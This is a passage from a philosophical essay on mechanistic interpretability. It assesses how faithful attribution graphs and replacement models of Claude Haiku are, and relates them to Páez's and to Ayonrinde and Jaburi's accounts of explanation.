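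Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the actual effect was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which connections mattered most.

They then disturbed the original network and the corrected replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Replacements with larger sets of features matched the original's next token more often but were slightly less faithful after these disturbances, so an approximation can get better at reproducing a network's output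 without getting better at reproducing its response to interference.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own method, on a model that is now two years old. They add that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens inside Haiku.

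Many of the failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. It answered B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature that is active on the words after "(b)". It didn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find features that seem to mark the correct option. In another case, Haiku refused a disguised request for malicious software, written with erratic spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

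The team that developed the method made all of these measurements. Others can run similar interventions on models that already have trained features, using circuit-tracer, a software package based on the two papers. They will have to choose their tests carefully. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and others, who found that existing measures of faithfulness can change a great deal with seemingly minor details of how researchers switch components off.

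### What replacement models do to Páez's argument

A replacement model is an approximation model, so the Dallas result supports Páez's general claim that people can learn about an opaque model from an imperfect imitation. It supports the claim better than a tree fitted to outputs would, because in 2019 he held that understanding a decision requires some grasp of the mechanism. The error terms also partly provide the disclosure he asked for. A researcher reading an attribution graph can see how much the features fail to cover, whereas an applicant cannot learn about guarantors from the lender's one-line rule. But if the features reproduce a layer's output by a different method from the layer's own, no error term will show the difference.

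Circuit tracing fits less well with his preference for global approximations because, like LIME, it explains one output at a time. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections between features that hold across all prompts, with some success for addition. But they found most of these connections hard to understand, partly because many strong ones link features that are never active together and so have no effect. At present, an attribution graph describes part of the model's mechanism for a single prompt, while a tree can approximate the whole model but doesn't describe its mechanism.

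The graphs are also hard to read. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Even the researchers mislabelled some of the addition features when they relied on example texts, and they found the errors only because they could check every sum of two numbers below 100. Páez requires an approximation to make sense to its intended users. A replacement model might meet this condition for specialists, but not for a patient or a loan applicant.

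Replacement models don't support the necessity claim either, since researchers can still intervene directly on a network's original units. Ameisen's team expects that graphs made from those units would also be informative. The features give researchers a better idea of where to intervene. Haiku's own answer, "Sacramento", became the main evidence for the Texas step.

Still, the researchers can't discard the replacement model as easily as an analyst can discard a tree after querying the lender's model, because they identified "the Texas features" by training the replacement and have no separate definition of them. Elgin doubts that scientists can always extract a truth from the model that led them to it, and her doubt has more force here. Yet "Haiku's answer depended partly on an intermediate step about Texas" seems simply true. It is a small truth about the mechanism, of a kind that Páez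 thought complexity had made impossible to discover.

### Whether mechanistic explanation is a separate kind

This sort of research, called mechanistic interpretability, is an attempt to explain a neural network by the causes at work inside it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat it as a third kind of interpretability, separate from both post hoc methods and models that are simple by design. They argue that post hoc methods produce accounts that merely correlate with a model's behaviour, while mechanistic research uncovers structure that is already in the model.

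They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must concern the network itself, not the software around it, such as a search tool. The things it refers to must exist in the network. It must trace every step from cause to effect, and evidence must be able to show that it is wrong.

Their central distinction is between two kinds of faithfulness. *Behavioural faithfulness* means that an explanation and a network give the same outputs, which is what fidelity measures. *Explanatory faithfulness* means that their intermediate states also match, layer by layer. Suppose two programs each take two inputs that are either −1 or 1. One program multiplies the inputs. The other checks whether they are equal and outputs 1 if they are and −1 if they aren't. Each program is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but their intermediate steps differ.

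Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to show that a network contains an explanation researchers can find. Defenders of the original argument say that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that, similarly, a network that predicts new cases very well has probably picked up real structure in the world. They apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network. If it correctly predicts the network's states at every layer, and intervening on those states has the expected effects, then the explanation probably resembles what the network does.

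One objection is that a replacement model is itself post hoc, since researchers add it after training. They fit features to the outputs of the MLP layers much as an analyst fits a tree to the outputs of a whole model, so the same weakness appears on a smaller scale. If two quantities inside a network nearly always rise together, the features may use one where the layer uses both, and the intermediate states will still match. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect reconstruction on the training data would not guarantee that the features use the same mechanism as the layer. An explanation could therefore satisfy the formal definition of explanatory faithfulness and still misdescribe what happens within each layer.

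Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer by requiring the match to survive interventions, as their version of the no-miracles argument already suggests. This would be a much better definition, but current replacement models would do badly under it because they diverge from the original within a few layers. They also have unexplained gaps wherever they use an error term or a fixed attention pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some mechanistic explanations are less accurate layer by layer, and noticeably change a network's performance when researchers substitute them for part of it.

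It is also uncertain whether the features really exist in the network. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature responded to only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to become more specific as their total number increased. How researchers divide the network into parts therefore depends partly on how many features they choose to train.

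Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept something close to this. They say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, and that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. This brings them surprisingly near to Páez, but they can still say that the purpose determines how much detail to include, while the network determines whether a description at that level is true. That is a good reply about detail, but it doesn't help if two sets of features are equally detailed, divide the calculation differently and pass the same tests.

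Mechanistic explanations therefore seem to differ from other post hoc explanations in degree, depending on what researchers have checked. The Dallas graph is more trustworthy than a regression fitted to COMPAS scores because its makers changed the step in question and saw the model's answer change. But an untested attribution graph may be less trustworthy than the diabetes tree, since Bastani and his co-authors at least compared some of the tree's what-if answers with those of the original forest.
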